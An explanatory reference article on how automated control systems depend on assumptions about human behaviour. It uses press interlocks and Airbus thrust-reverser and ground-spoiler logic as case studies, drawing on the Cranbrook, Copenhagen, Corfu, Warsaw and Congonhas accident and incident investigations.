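# Automated controls built on assumptions about human behaviour, and whether patching them works

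## How assumptions about people get into control systems

An automated control system measures something, compares the measurement with a target or rule, and acts on the result. Most such systems have people around them, such as operators who start them, pilots and drivers who supervise them, and passers-by who get in the way. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about what these people will do. The designer of a cockpit warning, for example, may assume that a pilot will respond within a few seconds. A *behavioural assumption* is a claim about what a person or other agent will do, where the system's safety depends on the claim being true, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *deviation* is behaviour that breaks the assumption, even if it breaks no rule. A pilot who does something sensible that no designer foresaw has deviated, and so has a worker who bypasses a safety guard.

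### A control loop with a person in it

A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and reads the temperature again, with no person in the loop. When a person joins the loop, they respond to the machine's output (a dial, a light, a movement) by moving a lever or pressing a button, and the machine takes that action as its input.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe the machine's half of this loop as a finite automaton, a standard computer science abstraction. It has sets of inputs I, outputs O and internal states S, and two rules. The rule λ: S × I → S gives the next state from the present state and the input, and the rule δ: S × I → O gives the output. Both rules cover only the inputs that the designer listed. If a person does something that isn't on the list, the machine may do nothing or drop into a default state. It may also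 register the action as a different input and move to a state that nobody planned. This happens easily with physical actions such as opening a valve.

So a designer who wants the whole loop to work has to treat the person as an automaton too, one who reads each display in a specified way and responds with an action from a fixed list. People read displays in more ways than anyone can list. Hollnagel and Dekker are long-standing critics of their own field, human factors (the study of how people and machines work together). They call the designer's picture of the job "work-as-imagined" and what people actually do "work-as-done", and hold that the two always differ.

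### A press with two buttons

Suppose a factory has a press that stamps metal sheets. A worker lays a sheet in the die, the shaped block under the ram, and the ram comes down. The controller's one safety rule is that the ram moves only while the left and right buttons are both held down. This rule is an *interlock*, a device or piece of logic that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold.

The rule tests whether two electrical contacts are closed, but the designer's concern is keeping fingers out of the die. The designer infers that if both contacts are closed, both hands are on the buttons, and so neither hand is in the die. But a strip of tape, a knee or a colleague can also close a contact. The rule therefore depends on three conditions that the logic does not check: the worker has one hand on each button, a worker who lets go cannot get a hand to the die before the ram has stopped,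 and nobody else reaches in from the far side.

Regulators have had to consider many such deviations in writing rules for real presses. The US federal rule, in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires that each hand control be protected against unintentional operation and that the controls be arranged so the operator must use both hands at once. *Two-Hand Trips*, guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adds that each operator should have a separate pair of controls when several people work one press, and that only a supervisor or safety engineer should be able to move the controls.

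The reaching hand becomes a number. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, gives the federal formula for the distance between the buttons and the die:

Ds = 63 inches per second × Ts

Here Ts is the time the press takes to stop. A press that stops in half a second needs its buttons more than 31.5 inches (80 cm) away. The regulation calls the figure of 63 inches per second the "hand speed constant". It is an assumption about how fast people move their hands, and it is wrong for anyone who moves faster. Distance matters even more on a press with a two-hand trip. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* explains that a two-hand trip needs only one push to start the stroke, while a two-hand control needs continued pressure. With a trip, the operator's hands are therefore free to move anywhere after the push.

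### Five kinds of assumption

Behavioural assumptions fall roughly into five kinds. The grouping is this reference's own, and a single system can carry several of them.

- *An action will not occur.* Nobody will reach into the press from behind; a pilot who has selected reverse thrust will not abandon the landing. These are hard to spot in a review, because the logic simply has a blank where the excluded action would have been.
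- *A response will come in time.* Something goes wrong, and a person does the right thing before a deadline. The assumption has two parts, the right action and the delay, and it can fail on either. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example.
- *An instruction will be obeyed.* The instruction may be an *operating procedure*, the written sequence of actions an operator is told to follow, or it may come from the machine at the moment of need. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction from an aircraft's collision avoidance system telling the pilot to climb, descend or change vertical speed.
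- *Someone is paying attention.* Driver assistance depends on this for hours at a stretch, during which there is usually nothing to respond to.
- *Another agent acts like the one the designer modelled.* This matters most for a *learned controller*, a system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training on data or simulated experience instead of hand-written rules. In *self-play*, for instance, a program trains with or against copies of itself, so its picture of other players comes from its own habits. There may be no sentence anywhere that states the assumption and that a reviewer could dispute.

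### Bainbridge's argument about leftover tasks

Automating people out of a control system because they are unreliable tends to backfire. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about process plants, is the classic account of why. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considers a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and automates accordingly. She sees two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. The second is that the operator is still left with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which there may be little support.

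Two jobs typically remain, taking over when the automation fails and watching for the moment when it does.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After enough years of only monitoring, an expert may become a novice again. The operator also needs a feel for the current state of the plant, and Bainbridge observes that manual operators may arrive a quarter to half an hour before they take control to build this up. An operator who must act at once doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the process.

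Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer has the job because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, so the human monitor has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

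A designer who sets out to stop relying on people still ends up making two of the five kinds of assumption, that people will pay attention and that they will respond in time. The automation has also made the conditions for doing both worse.

### What later work has upheld and qualified

The claim that manual skill fades needs qualifying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, although only 2 of the 16 reported practising at least sometimes with all the aids off. They did worse at keeping track of position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. They also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight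 20% of the time with the autopilot on, against 6.9% when they flew by hand on raw instruments. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the results suggest that Bainbridge was more right about knowledge than about manual skill.

Her broader point has become a general hypothesis, the "lumberjack effect" (taller trees fall harder). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. More automation was associated with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance once the automation failed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) replicated part of this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. The software resolved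 conflicts between aircraft by itself for half of the students, and only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths for the rest. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30, and the students who had only highlighting were faster to resolve the missed conflicts.

Results from students may not hold for controllers, however, and the main evidence against the hypothesis comes from professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) ran licensed nuclear crews through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted drop in performance under failure did not appear. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped crews through the procedures kept working and may well have helped them cope. The objection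 is strong, though they are defending their own model, and they concede that it is still unclear how far the effect extends to real work settings.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while giving them only superficial attention.

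### Why rare deviations escape testing

Wrong assumptions about operators go unnoticed partly because a machine runs far less in trials than in use. A maker may test a new press for some thousands of strokes, and customers then run it for millions. Rare behaviour will probably not appear in the trial, and a trial long enough to catch it soon becomes too expensive for anyone to run. Often the behaviour also does harm only when the machine is in a particular state, so the dangerous combination is rarer still.

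More trials of the same sort would not fix the rest of the problem, because the people who write the tests tend to share the designers' assumptions about the operator. The test operator uses both hands to press the two buttons because the script requires it. Bainbridge makes the related point that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults.

Some deviations arise only once the system is in use. Hollnagel and Dekker recount a study of anaesthetic teams who received new patient monitors for heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to complete an elaborate set-up before each operation, relabelling channels and forcing the display into a layout that it did not offer by default. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. No trial before delivery could have included this routine, since the staff invented it to make the delivered machine usable. The routine also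 let them keep patients under observation, and Hollnagel and Dekker argue more broadly that the gaps in a design are mostly filled by variation in how people work. Deviations that help or do no harm do not lead to accident reports.

Assumptions about people can also reduce how much testing a system gets. Safety engineers give each possible failure a *hazard classification*, a severity grade that sets how improbable the designer must show the failure to be. If they grade a failure as less severe because they assume a person will catch it, the designer has to meet a lower standard of proof.

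### Kinds of fix

Suppose a worker on the hypothetical press tapes one button down to free a hand for steadying the sheet, and the factory finds out.

The cheapest remedy is instruction or training, such as a notice, a course or a revised operating procedure. Bainbridge doubts how well this works, because procedures cannot cover every possibility, and employers then rely on people trained to follow instructions to supply the missing intelligence. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Strauch compares three landing accidents in which crews left airspeed to the automatic throttle and failed to monitor it. At New York in 1984, the aircraft touched down 30 knots too fast. At Amsterdam in 2009, the speed fell to 107 knots when the crew had selected 144, and at San Francisco in 2013 it fell about 20 knots too low. The error recurred even though investigators had published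 it after the first accident and the industry reads accident reports closely. Yet Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, also thinks that flying has become safer since 1983, partly because of better training and procedures.

The next option is a warning, such as a buzzer that sounds when a button on the press has been down for longer than a stroke. People can misread warnings or switch them off. Strauch describes pipeline controllers who misdiagnosed the alarms from a ruptured oil pipeline in Michigan for over 17 hours in 2010 and pumped more oil through it in the meantime. He also credits the systems that alert pilots to terrain ahead with greatly reducing crashes into it. Those alerts come early and are easy for pilots to interpret.

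The engineers can instead add a condition to the logic, so that both buttons must be released between strokes. Operators can then no longer tape a button down, but they can still press one with a knee, because the designer is still inferring from the button contacts where the hands are. A change like this is a *patch*, which handles the particular deviation that was discovered but leaves the underlying assumption in place. Instructions and warnings are usually patches as well.

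A *structural fix* is a change after which safety no longer depends on the behavioural assumption, or depends on it much less. Bainbridge gives designers a good rule for finding one, which is to check the effects of actions except where operators must follow a specific sequence. Such a check assumes nothing about how the person produced the effect. On the press, a sensor could stop the ram whenever anything other than the sheet is in the die, regardless of whose hand it is or how the buttons were pressed. A mechanical feeder would go further by removing the need to reach in.

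Structural fixes have drawbacks too. US regulators once had an absolute rule of "no hands in die". According to a directive from Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, they revised it because operation had not become hazard-free, redundant backup guards had not significantly improved safety, and there were doubts about whether industry could meet the rule technically or afford it. Federal OSHA turned to making better use of a single safeguard, and in 1975 it added provisions for work with hands in the die.

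The last kind of fix is a new model of behaviour. The factory films its workers and measures how fast they reach, and the developer of a learned controller retrains it on a wider range of people. Safety still depends on predicting what people will do, and it improves only as much as the prediction does. Hollnagel and Dekker would begin by asking the workers what obstacles the design puts in their way. On this press, the workers would say that the sheet slips, and a clamp would leave them with no reason to reach for the tape.

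## Thrust reversers and aborted landings, 1978 to 2024

Since at least the 1970s, aircraft makers have assumed that a pilot who selects reverse thrust will stay on the runway and stop. Occasionally, pilots instead push the thrust levers forward again for a *go-around*, abandoning the landing and climbing away. In 1978, one such attempt at Cranbrook, Canada, ended in a crash that killed 42 people. In 2022, an Airbus A320 attempting a go-around at Copenhagen crossed the edge of the runway at a height of a few feet, even though Airbus had considered the Cranbrook scenario when it designed the aircraft.

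### Why the logic needs to know about the ground

A thrust reverser is a set of doors that turns some of a jet engine's airflow forwards, so that the engine helps to slow the aircraft. On the A320, the pilot lifts a latch on each thrust lever and pulls the lever back past the idle stop to open the doors. Pushing the lever forward closes, or *stows*, them. (The levers also affect the ground spoilers on the wings, which the next section covers.)

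An open reverser is dangerous in the air. Its engine no longer pushes the aircraft forwards, the open doors add drag, and if the other engine is at high power, the aircraft swings towards the side with the open doors. Makers therefore fit an interlock that lets the doors open only while a "weight on wheels" signal is present. The signal comes from sensors on the main landing gear, which detect when the aircraft's weight is compressing the shock absorbers.

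Closing the reverser doors is a harder problem. It takes a second or two, and a pilot who is going around may leave the ground before the doors have shut. If the system cuts off hydraulic pressure in flight to keep the doors from opening, the doors cannot close either.

### Cranbrook

Pacific Western Airlines Flight 314, a Boeing 737-200, landed at Cranbrook, British Columbia, on 11 February 1978. It was snowing, and a vehicle was sweeping the runway. The airport had only an advisory radio service, whose staff expected the aircraft at 13:05, based on an estimate from Calgary. The crew touched down at 12:55 without having made the customary position report on the way in, which would have given the driver about seven minutes to leave the runway.

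According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident review, *Pacific Western Airlines Flight 314, C-FPWC*, the pilot selected reverse thrust at touchdown and then saw the vehicle about 1,250 feet (380 m) ahead. The pilot cancelled reverse thrust at once and raised the nose. The aircraft lifted off after about 2.5 seconds on the runway and cleared the vehicle.

On this aircraft, a valve let hydraulic pressure reach the reversers only while the landing gear was compressed, so the pressure stopped at lift-off. The right reverser stowed, but the left one was still partly open, and the airflow pushed its doors fully open. In Boeing's later flight tests, doors that began to move from a nearly closed position opened fully in about eight seconds. A cable linkage then pulled the left engine back to idle, as Boeing had designed it to do if a reverser opened in flight, while the right engine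 stayed near full power. The aircraft climbed to 300 or 400 feet, banked steeply to the left and hit the ground. Of the 49 people on board, 42 died.

The pilots could restore the pressure only with a pair of override switches on the overhead panel behind them. These were for maintenance, and safety wire held their guards closed. Investigators found the left guard open and its wire broken, with the switch still in the normal position. The FAA suggests that someone reaching for the switch may have let go of the right rudder pedal or briefly pressed the left one.

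Boeing had warned pilots about this in an amendment to the operations manual dated 20 September 1977, less than five months before the accident: "Do not attempt a go-around after reverse thrust has been initiated". The warning explained that a reverser might fail to return to forward thrust. US design standards did not cover the manoeuvre because it was not considered an appropriate procedure, so engineers did not have to design for it.

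There was already evidence that pilots might try to go around after selecting reverse, despite warnings against it. In April 1976 the captain of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 727 at Ketchikan selected reverse, found the braking poor and tried to go around. The reverser mechanism did not disengage fully, so he could not get forward thrust, and the aircraft ended up in a ravine beyond the runway. That airline's handbook also cautioned against going around after selecting reverse. At Cranbrook, obeying the manual would have meant staying on a runway with a vehicle a few seconds ahead. When an Ozark Airlines DC-9 hit a snowplough while landing at Sioux Falls in 1983, the aircraft lost its right wing and the plough's driver died.

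### Canada writes a scenario into certification

The design standards of Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, already required that pilots be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill. In guidance dated 1 May 1986, now Advisory Circular 525-005, the regulator interpreted this to include what the FAA calls the "Cranbrook maneuver". The aircraft touches down normally, the reversers open and reverse thrust builds up, the pilot decides to go around, the reversers stow, and the aircraft takes off under full forward thrust. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft will not become airborne with an unlocked reverser, or with one engine in forward thrust and the other in reverse.

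Transport Canada also requires the flight manual to prohibit a go-around after the reversers have deployed, but it does not accept the prohibition as adequate by itself, a considerable change from the pre-1978 position. The manufacturer must assume that some pilots will go around anyway.

The FAA issued no equivalent circular, but it did tighten its rule on reversers that open in flight. From 1977 a maker had to show either that the pilot could restore the reverser to forward thrust or that the aircraft could fly and land safely with it in any position. From August 1990 the maker had to show both, because a reverser that opens in flight usually suffers damage and may no longer close. More changes took effect on 24 September 2024. According to AIN's trade press report *FAA Advisory Circular Addresses Unwanted Reverse Thrust* (2024), makers must now show that any *failure condition* that would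 prevent continued safe flight and landing is extremely improbable. It is doubtful that this would have helped much at Copenhagen, where every component worked as designed.

### The A320's stow logic

The French authority certified the A320-211, an early variant, in November 1988. It did not require Airbus to examine aborted landings after reverser selection, but Airbus did so anyway. The Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024) gives the result, which applies to aircraft with the CFM56 engine, one of two types originally offered.

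Each engine has its own computer, the engine control unit, which receives the angle of its thrust lever and a ground signal. Call the lever angle θ. It runs from −22.5° at full reverse, through −4.2° at reverse idle and 0° at forward idle, to 45° at full forward thrust. Let G be true when both main landing gears are compressed. The rules are then:

- Open the doors if G is true and θ ≤ −4.2°.
- Close the doors if G is true and θ > −4.2°.
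- If G is true at the moment θ rises past −4.2°, *latch* the stow command, holding it for 8 seconds or until all four doors are shut, even if G becomes false in the meantime.

The latch addresses the failure at Cranbrook. If a pilot pushes the levers forward with the wheels firmly on the runway and lifts off a moment later, the doors keep closing. But if G is false as the lever passes −4.2° and becomes true afterwards, the computer starts to close the doors without latching the command, and stops as soon as G becomes false again.

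The latch is therefore closer to a patch than to a structural fix. It removes the need for the pilot to obey the manual only while both main wheels are pressing on the ground. The Canadian circular has much the same condition, since its sequence begins with a normal touchdown and does not mention a bounce.

Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*, a June 2023 article for pilots, describes the last part of the logic differently. It says the computer does not send a signal to start stowing if the computed status is "flight" when the lever leaves the reverse range, and it mentions no later attempt when the wheels touch again. Both versions explain why a reverser might stay open after a bounce, but under the Danish version a long enough second touchdown would close it. The Danish version is probably the accurate one, because it matches what happened when Airbus tested a control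 unit with the same software, and the article is likely simplified for pilots.

### Copenhagen, engine by engine

On 8 April 2022 an A320 from Lisbon, with 102 passengers and 7 crew, approached Copenhagen's runway 30 in a gusting crosswind from the left. The commander, who was flying, selected maximum reverse just as a left wheel touched down, before the shock absorbers had compressed. He then disliked the aircraft's attitude and pushed the thrust levers fully forward. The table gives the Danish Accident Investigation Board's sequence of events, in which a fraction of a second around 10:05:26 accounts for the whole difference between the engines.

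| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and crew | Engine 1 (left) | Engine 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05:24 | Left wheel starts to spin; commander selects maximum reverse | Doors shut, no ground signal yet | Doors shut, no ground signal yet |
| 10:05:25 | Both main gears compress | Doors unlock and start to open | Doors unlock and start to open |
| 10:05:26 | Left gear briefly extends; commander selects full forward thrust | Computer receives "air" as the lever moves forward, so no latch | Computer receives "ground" as the lever moves forward, so it latches the stow command |
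| 10:05:28 | Aircraft bounces, left gear first and then right | Doors still open | Doors closed and locked |
| 10:05:29 | First officer selects go-around flap | Computer holds the engine at idle | Engine accelerates |
| 10:05:36 | After two more touches of the left gear, aircraft crosses the left runway edge | Idle, doors open | High thrust |
| 10:05:40 | Aircraft climbs through about 10 feet; gear selected up | Idle, doors open | High thrust |
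| 10:07:24 | Crew shut down engine 1 at 1,200 feet | Off | High thrust |

Both computers ran the same logic but got different results because the gear and lever signals reach each engine through separate equipment, and each step adds a small delay. The two levers may also have been slightly out of line as the commander pushed them. Airbus concluded that the opposite result, with the right reverser stuck and the left one stowed, was just as likely.

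The entries for the two computers at 10:05:26 are a reconstruction, because the flight recorder stored the lever angle only once a second and the gear signal four times a second, and it stored the gear signal from only one side. Investigators could show that the lever movement and the bounce overlapped but could not determine their exact order. They accepted the explanation because they had ruled out the alternatives. The manufacturers found only minor defects in the reverser's parts, and neither engine computer had logged a fault. On a test rig, every actuator closed and locked within two seconds under the calculated air load, and could have coped with a load about 50% higher.

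Hydraulic pressure was not the problem here, although it had been at Cranbrook. After a reverser opened in mid-air on a Boeing 767 in 1991, a change in regulations led Airbus to add a separate shut-off valve for each reverser on the A320 family. The valve stays open for 15 seconds after the ground signal disappears so that the doors can finish stowing. The valve's logic therefore allowed for a take-off during stowing, but the engine computer had stopped commanding the doors to close.

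The aircraft drifted left off the runway at a height of about 10 feet and nearly hit obstacles on the ground. The commander used at most 55% of the available right rudder, partly because a blue index was missing from his display. After an engine failure, this index normally shows the pilot how much sideslip gives the best climb. Airbus's display software replaces it with a warning flag when a reverser is open and the engine is at automatic idle, so the commander lost it when he needed it. The index reappeared once the crew had shut the engine down.

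Automatic idle probably prevented a much worse outcome. It responds to the position of the reverser doors, regardless of what the pilot has done with the lever, so it follows Bainbridge's advice to check the effects of actions. The crew also raised the landing gear early, whereas at Cranbrook it stayed down. Boeing's tests of the 737 found that the aircraft was only marginally controllable with the gear down and the flaps moving, but adequately controllable with the gear up and the flaps at 15 degrees.

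### A pilot who did not know he was breaking the rule

Both Copenhagen pilots knew that selecting reverse committed them to a full stop. Their airline had repeated the rule in large type in a safety bulletin on 4 April, four days before the flight. The reminder did not help because the commander was unaware that he had selected reverse. He believed he had started the go-around before touchdown. The first officer was watching the central screens for signs that the spoilers and reversers had deployed, saw none before the commander called for a go-around, and reacted by instinct.

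The Danish Accident Investigation Board therefore judged that the decision was likely a mistake and not an intentional violation. Another bulletin would probably have added little. The procedure requires pilots to select reverse immediately after touchdown, but in gusty wind that is also when a bounce is likely and when they have most reason to abandon the landing.

Both pilots were also convinced that pushing the levers fully forward would stow the reversers, as it nearly always does. The commander had done it in 2019, when both reversers stowed during an aborted landing. One door on engine 1 then unlatched at about 100 feet, but a second lock held it almost shut. The crew shut that engine down too. No authority investigated, because the occurrence was not severe enough.

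An earlier Airbus incident resembled the Copenhagen one more closely. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes it in *Airbus A300-B4-622R, TF-ELK, 10 January 2011*. The crew selected reverse after touching down at East Midlands in a gusty crosswind, bounced and went around, but the right reverser failed to stow. The tail struck the ground, and the climb did not improve appreciably until 47 seconds after lift-off. In 2012 Airbus published an article on an A300-600 event of this kind, which it attributed to a different root cause from Copenhagen's, in a different reverser system. The pilots' actions were almost the same, though, and anyone asking whether pilots abort landings during a bounce could have consulted the case.

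### How rare is the deviation?

After Copenhagen, Airbus looked for the deviation in recorded data from 3.4 million A320-family flights by 31 operators. Crews went around after selecting reverse and touching the ground on about one flight in a million. Across the whole fleet, with all four engine types, that is about one such go-around a month.

A rate of one in a million implies only three or four cases in Airbus's sample, so the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate was still higher than Airbus had expected. The commander's second event in three years could mean that the deviation is concentrated in certain pilots or habits, such as pulling the levers back very early, but one pilot is far too little evidence to settle that.

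The estimate helps to explain how the weakness stayed hidden from 1988 to 2022. A320-family aircraft with CFM56 engines had made more than 95 million flights by the time of the incident. If the rate had held throughout, their crews had gone around after selecting reverse roughly 95 times, though this is a rough figure because the rate comes from a mixture of engine types. Copenhagen was the first case in Airbus's records in which the computer failed to command a stow. The failure therefore required a one-in-a-million deviation, followed by bad timing that occurred in perhaps one deviation in a hundred. The other go-arounds mostly ended well, so crews had no reason to doubt the logic and Airbus had no accident to investigate.

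The same calculation weakens one of the arguments for patience. EASA, the European regulator, gave Airbus time for a thorough design review, and the first reason it considered was the 95 million flights without a similar problem. Nearly all of those flights ended in an ordinary landing, which did not test the latch in a bounce, so the relevant experience was closer to 95 events than 95 million. EASA also considered that the scenario required a deviation from procedure, that a recurrence was a remote possibility, that the review would be complex, and that changing the reverser system might introduce a new fault. The risk of a new fault is a serious concern in software that opens and closes reversers. However, the review needed to take the deviation from procedure as its starting point.

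### Corfu

The second pilot can also break the assumption. The AAIB's *Airbus A320-214, G-EZGY* (2025) covers a night landing at Corfu on 19 June 2024, with 174 passengers, in an A320 with the same engine model as the Copenhagen aircraft. The co-pilot, who was flying, held the nose up for too long before landing, and the aircraft touched down about 660 m past the runway threshold, at or just past the end of the touchdown zone.

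The co-pilot believed he was within the zone and selected reverse idle. At almost the same moment, the commander called "I have control" and pushed the levers fully forward, because he thought they were still airborne beyond the zone, where company policy was to go around. Airbus's procedures do not require the flying pilot to announce that reverse is selected. The commander probably realised what had happened when he felt the levers leave the reverse position, but by then they were already at full thrust.

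This time the reverser doors, which had been opening for about two seconds, closed again as the aircraft's weight settled onto the nose gear. But the commander now knew that he had broken the rule. Over the next several seconds he moved the levers to maximum reverse, back to full thrust, partly back again, briefly to full thrust, and finally to maximum reverse with full braking. Both pilots called "stop" at about the same time. The aircraft stopped about 340 m before the end of the runway. Airbus's modelling suggests that it could have completed the take-off and cleared the nearest obstacles by about 250 feet.

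The commander knew about the Copenhagen incident, and the AAIB reports that the thought of a stuck reverser added to his hesitation. Airbus had spent 2023 publicising the hazard so that crews would not start a go-around after selecting reverse. But the publicity also gave a pilot who had already started one by accident a reason to doubt whether to continue. Airbus's technique manual did cover that situation, at least in the 2021 edition that the Copenhagen crew's airline used. It contained an instruction not to start a go-around after selecting reverse, followed by an easily overlooked instruction to complete the go-around if the pilot did start one.

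### Manual text, engine software and certification rule

Airbus started with the manual, where in May 2023 it moved the instruction to stop after selecting reverse from the second layer ("nice to know") to the first ("need to know"). The article followed in June and a training video in October. The Corfu incident happened the next year. One incident cannot show that the campaign failed to reduce the rate, and nobody has published a new count. But Corfu does show that the instruction doesn't help a pilot who doesn't know that reverse is selected. A spoken callout might help, though it would add a task to the busiest seconds of the landing.

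Airbus nevertheless makes a reasonable case for the procedure. A crew that always stops after selecting reverse is safe from this fault on any aircraft with any engine, and from faults that nobody has found yet, whereas a software change removes one known weakness in one family of engines. The A300 incident supports the point, since it involved a different fault and the same rule would have prevented it. The Danish Accident Investigation Board agrees that procedures protect against scenarios designers have not fully considered, and it encourages airlines to train crews on this procedure and check compliance in their flight data.

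The Danish investigators and Airbus disagree about how effective the prohibition can be. The investigators expect pilots to keep aborting landings after selecting reverse, regardless of what is in the manuals. They give the example of a vehicle or aircraft entering the runway, as at Cranbrook. They consider a change to the engine software the most effective barrier. Airbus still maintains that following the procedure would prevent a recurrence, but it decided that one go-around a month was too much risk and began developing new logic for stowing the reversers.

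Airbus describes the new logic only as "enhanced", so outsiders cannot tell whether it is another patch. If the computer merely allows for a short gap in the ground signal, a longer bounce might still make it fail. It would be a structural fix if the computer closed any open door whenever the lever was forward, in the air or on the ground, because safety would no longer depend on when the pilot changes their mind. But the computer would then have to command the reverser in flight, and engineers would need to show that it could never open a door by mistake. A separate change to the display software, scheduled for 2026, is meant to keep the sideslip index visible while a reverser is open.

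The third fix is a certification rule. The Danish Accident Investigation Board asked EASA to make manufacturers evaluate an aborted landing during a bounce, "in its most aggravated form". This would extend the Canadian approach to the case the Canadian scenario left out, and it would have worldwide effect because nearly every new airliner needs European approval. But it would apply only to new designs. Airbus has reviewed its existing aircraft and found the weakness only in A320s and A340s with CFM56 engines. For other makers' aircraft already in service, the Danish investigators could only encourage regulators to make sure someone checks for the weakness.

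Airbus planned to have the software ready in 2025 for the CFM56-5B, the engine version on most of the affected aircraft. The Danish investigators asked EASA to make it mandatory throughout that fleet. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the software has entered service, or whether EASA has mandated it or changed the certification rule. The firm plan never included the older CFM56-5A or the CFM56-5C. Relatively few of these engines remain in use, and Airbus expects airlines to retire them. Until then, crews flying with them will still depend on the instruction in the manual.

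## Ground spoilers and the position of the thrust levers

The thrust levers that command an A320's reversers also help to control its *ground spoilers*, panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown. Just after touchdown, the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight. The raised panels destroy most of the lift and add drag, so the weight settles onto the wheels and the tyres can grip during braking. Before landing, pilots usually also select automatic braking, which applies the wheel brakes without the pedals and adjusts them to hold a chosen deceleration.

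Spoilers can cause an accident in two opposite ways. If they rise in flight or during take-off, the aircraft loses lift it needs. If they stay down after landing, the tyres are too lightly loaded to brake well. Designers guard against the first danger by adding conditions that must be met before the spoilers rise, but each condition can also go unmet on a runway where the crew badly needs to stop.

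### The A320's conditions

Airbus set out the lever conditions in manual pages that European regulators circulated with EASA's *Airbus A318/A319/A320/A321 Standard Operating Procedures* (2008). With the conditions for being on the ground added, the rule for full deployment is roughly:

S = G ∧ [(A ∧ L₁ ∧ L₂) ∨ (R₁ ∧ R₂)]

S means that the spoilers rise. G is true when the main landing gear is compressed or the wheels are spinning fast enough, though the details have varied between versions. A is true if the pilot armed the spoilers before landing. L₁ and L₂ are true when the left and right levers are at or near idle, or in reverse, and R₁ and R₂ are true only when those levers are in reverse. Automatic braking starts only if S is true.

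If one thrust lever is left well forward, neither of the two alternative lever conditions for deploying the ground spoilers is met. The spoilers then stay down whatever the other lever, the wheels and the brake pedals are doing, and the automatic brakes stay off too. This logic is built on the assumption that a pilot who wants to stop will pull both levers back.

### Warsaw

The first serious failure involved G. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard reports of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They also held the right wing low, the standard technique for the crosswind the tower had reported. By touchdown the wind had shifted and was mostly behind them.

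The right wheels touched down about 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later, at about 1,525 m. G was false until then because it required either a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main gear or wheels turning at 72 knots, and the wheels were skimming over standing water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

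The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also cited design features that limited the use of the brakes. The crew's technique was correct for the wind they expected. The designers had assumed that both main gears would take weight almost together, but they don't in a wing-low landing at extra speed, which the rules allow.

By most accounts, Airbus then cut the required load to about two tonnes. The A320 logic also came to include a partial extension, in which the spoilers rise slightly when one main gear is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse. The loss of lift helps push the other gear down, which meets the missing condition. The change is clever, but it also reduces lift for a pilot who touches down on one main gear, selects reverse and then decides to go around, as the commander at Copenhagen did.

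### Congonhas

On 17 July 2007, a TAM Airlines A320 from Porto Alegre landed at night on the wet main runway at Congonhas, in the middle of São Paulo. Four days earlier, maintenance staff had locked out the right engine's thrust reverser, as the rules for minor defects allowed. De Camargo (2012), who works for the Brazilian accident investigation authority, CENIPA, gives the recorded sequence in *Accident Investigation*.

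The left lever moved to idle at about 10 feet, as an automatic voice called "RETARD" to remind the pilots to pull back the levers. The right lever stayed in the climb position, where it normally sits during an approach with automatic thrust. The aircraft touched down at about 140 knots, and the left lever moved to reverse about 2.5 seconds later. L₂ and R₂ were both false, so the spoilers did not deploy and the automatic brakes did not engage. The pilots first pressed the brake pedals about six seconds after touchdown and reached full pressure five seconds after that.

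The right engine was meanwhile pushing the aircraft forwards. The FAA's *Thrust Lever Position during Landing with One Deactivated Thrust Reverser* (2007) explains that automatic thrust switches off in a normal landing when both levers reach idle. If one lever is still at climb, automatic thrust stays on and adds power to hold the approach speed. It disconnects when the other engine goes into reverse, leaving the thrust at its last value. The A320's levers do not move as the thrust changes, so the pilots had no movement to see or feel.

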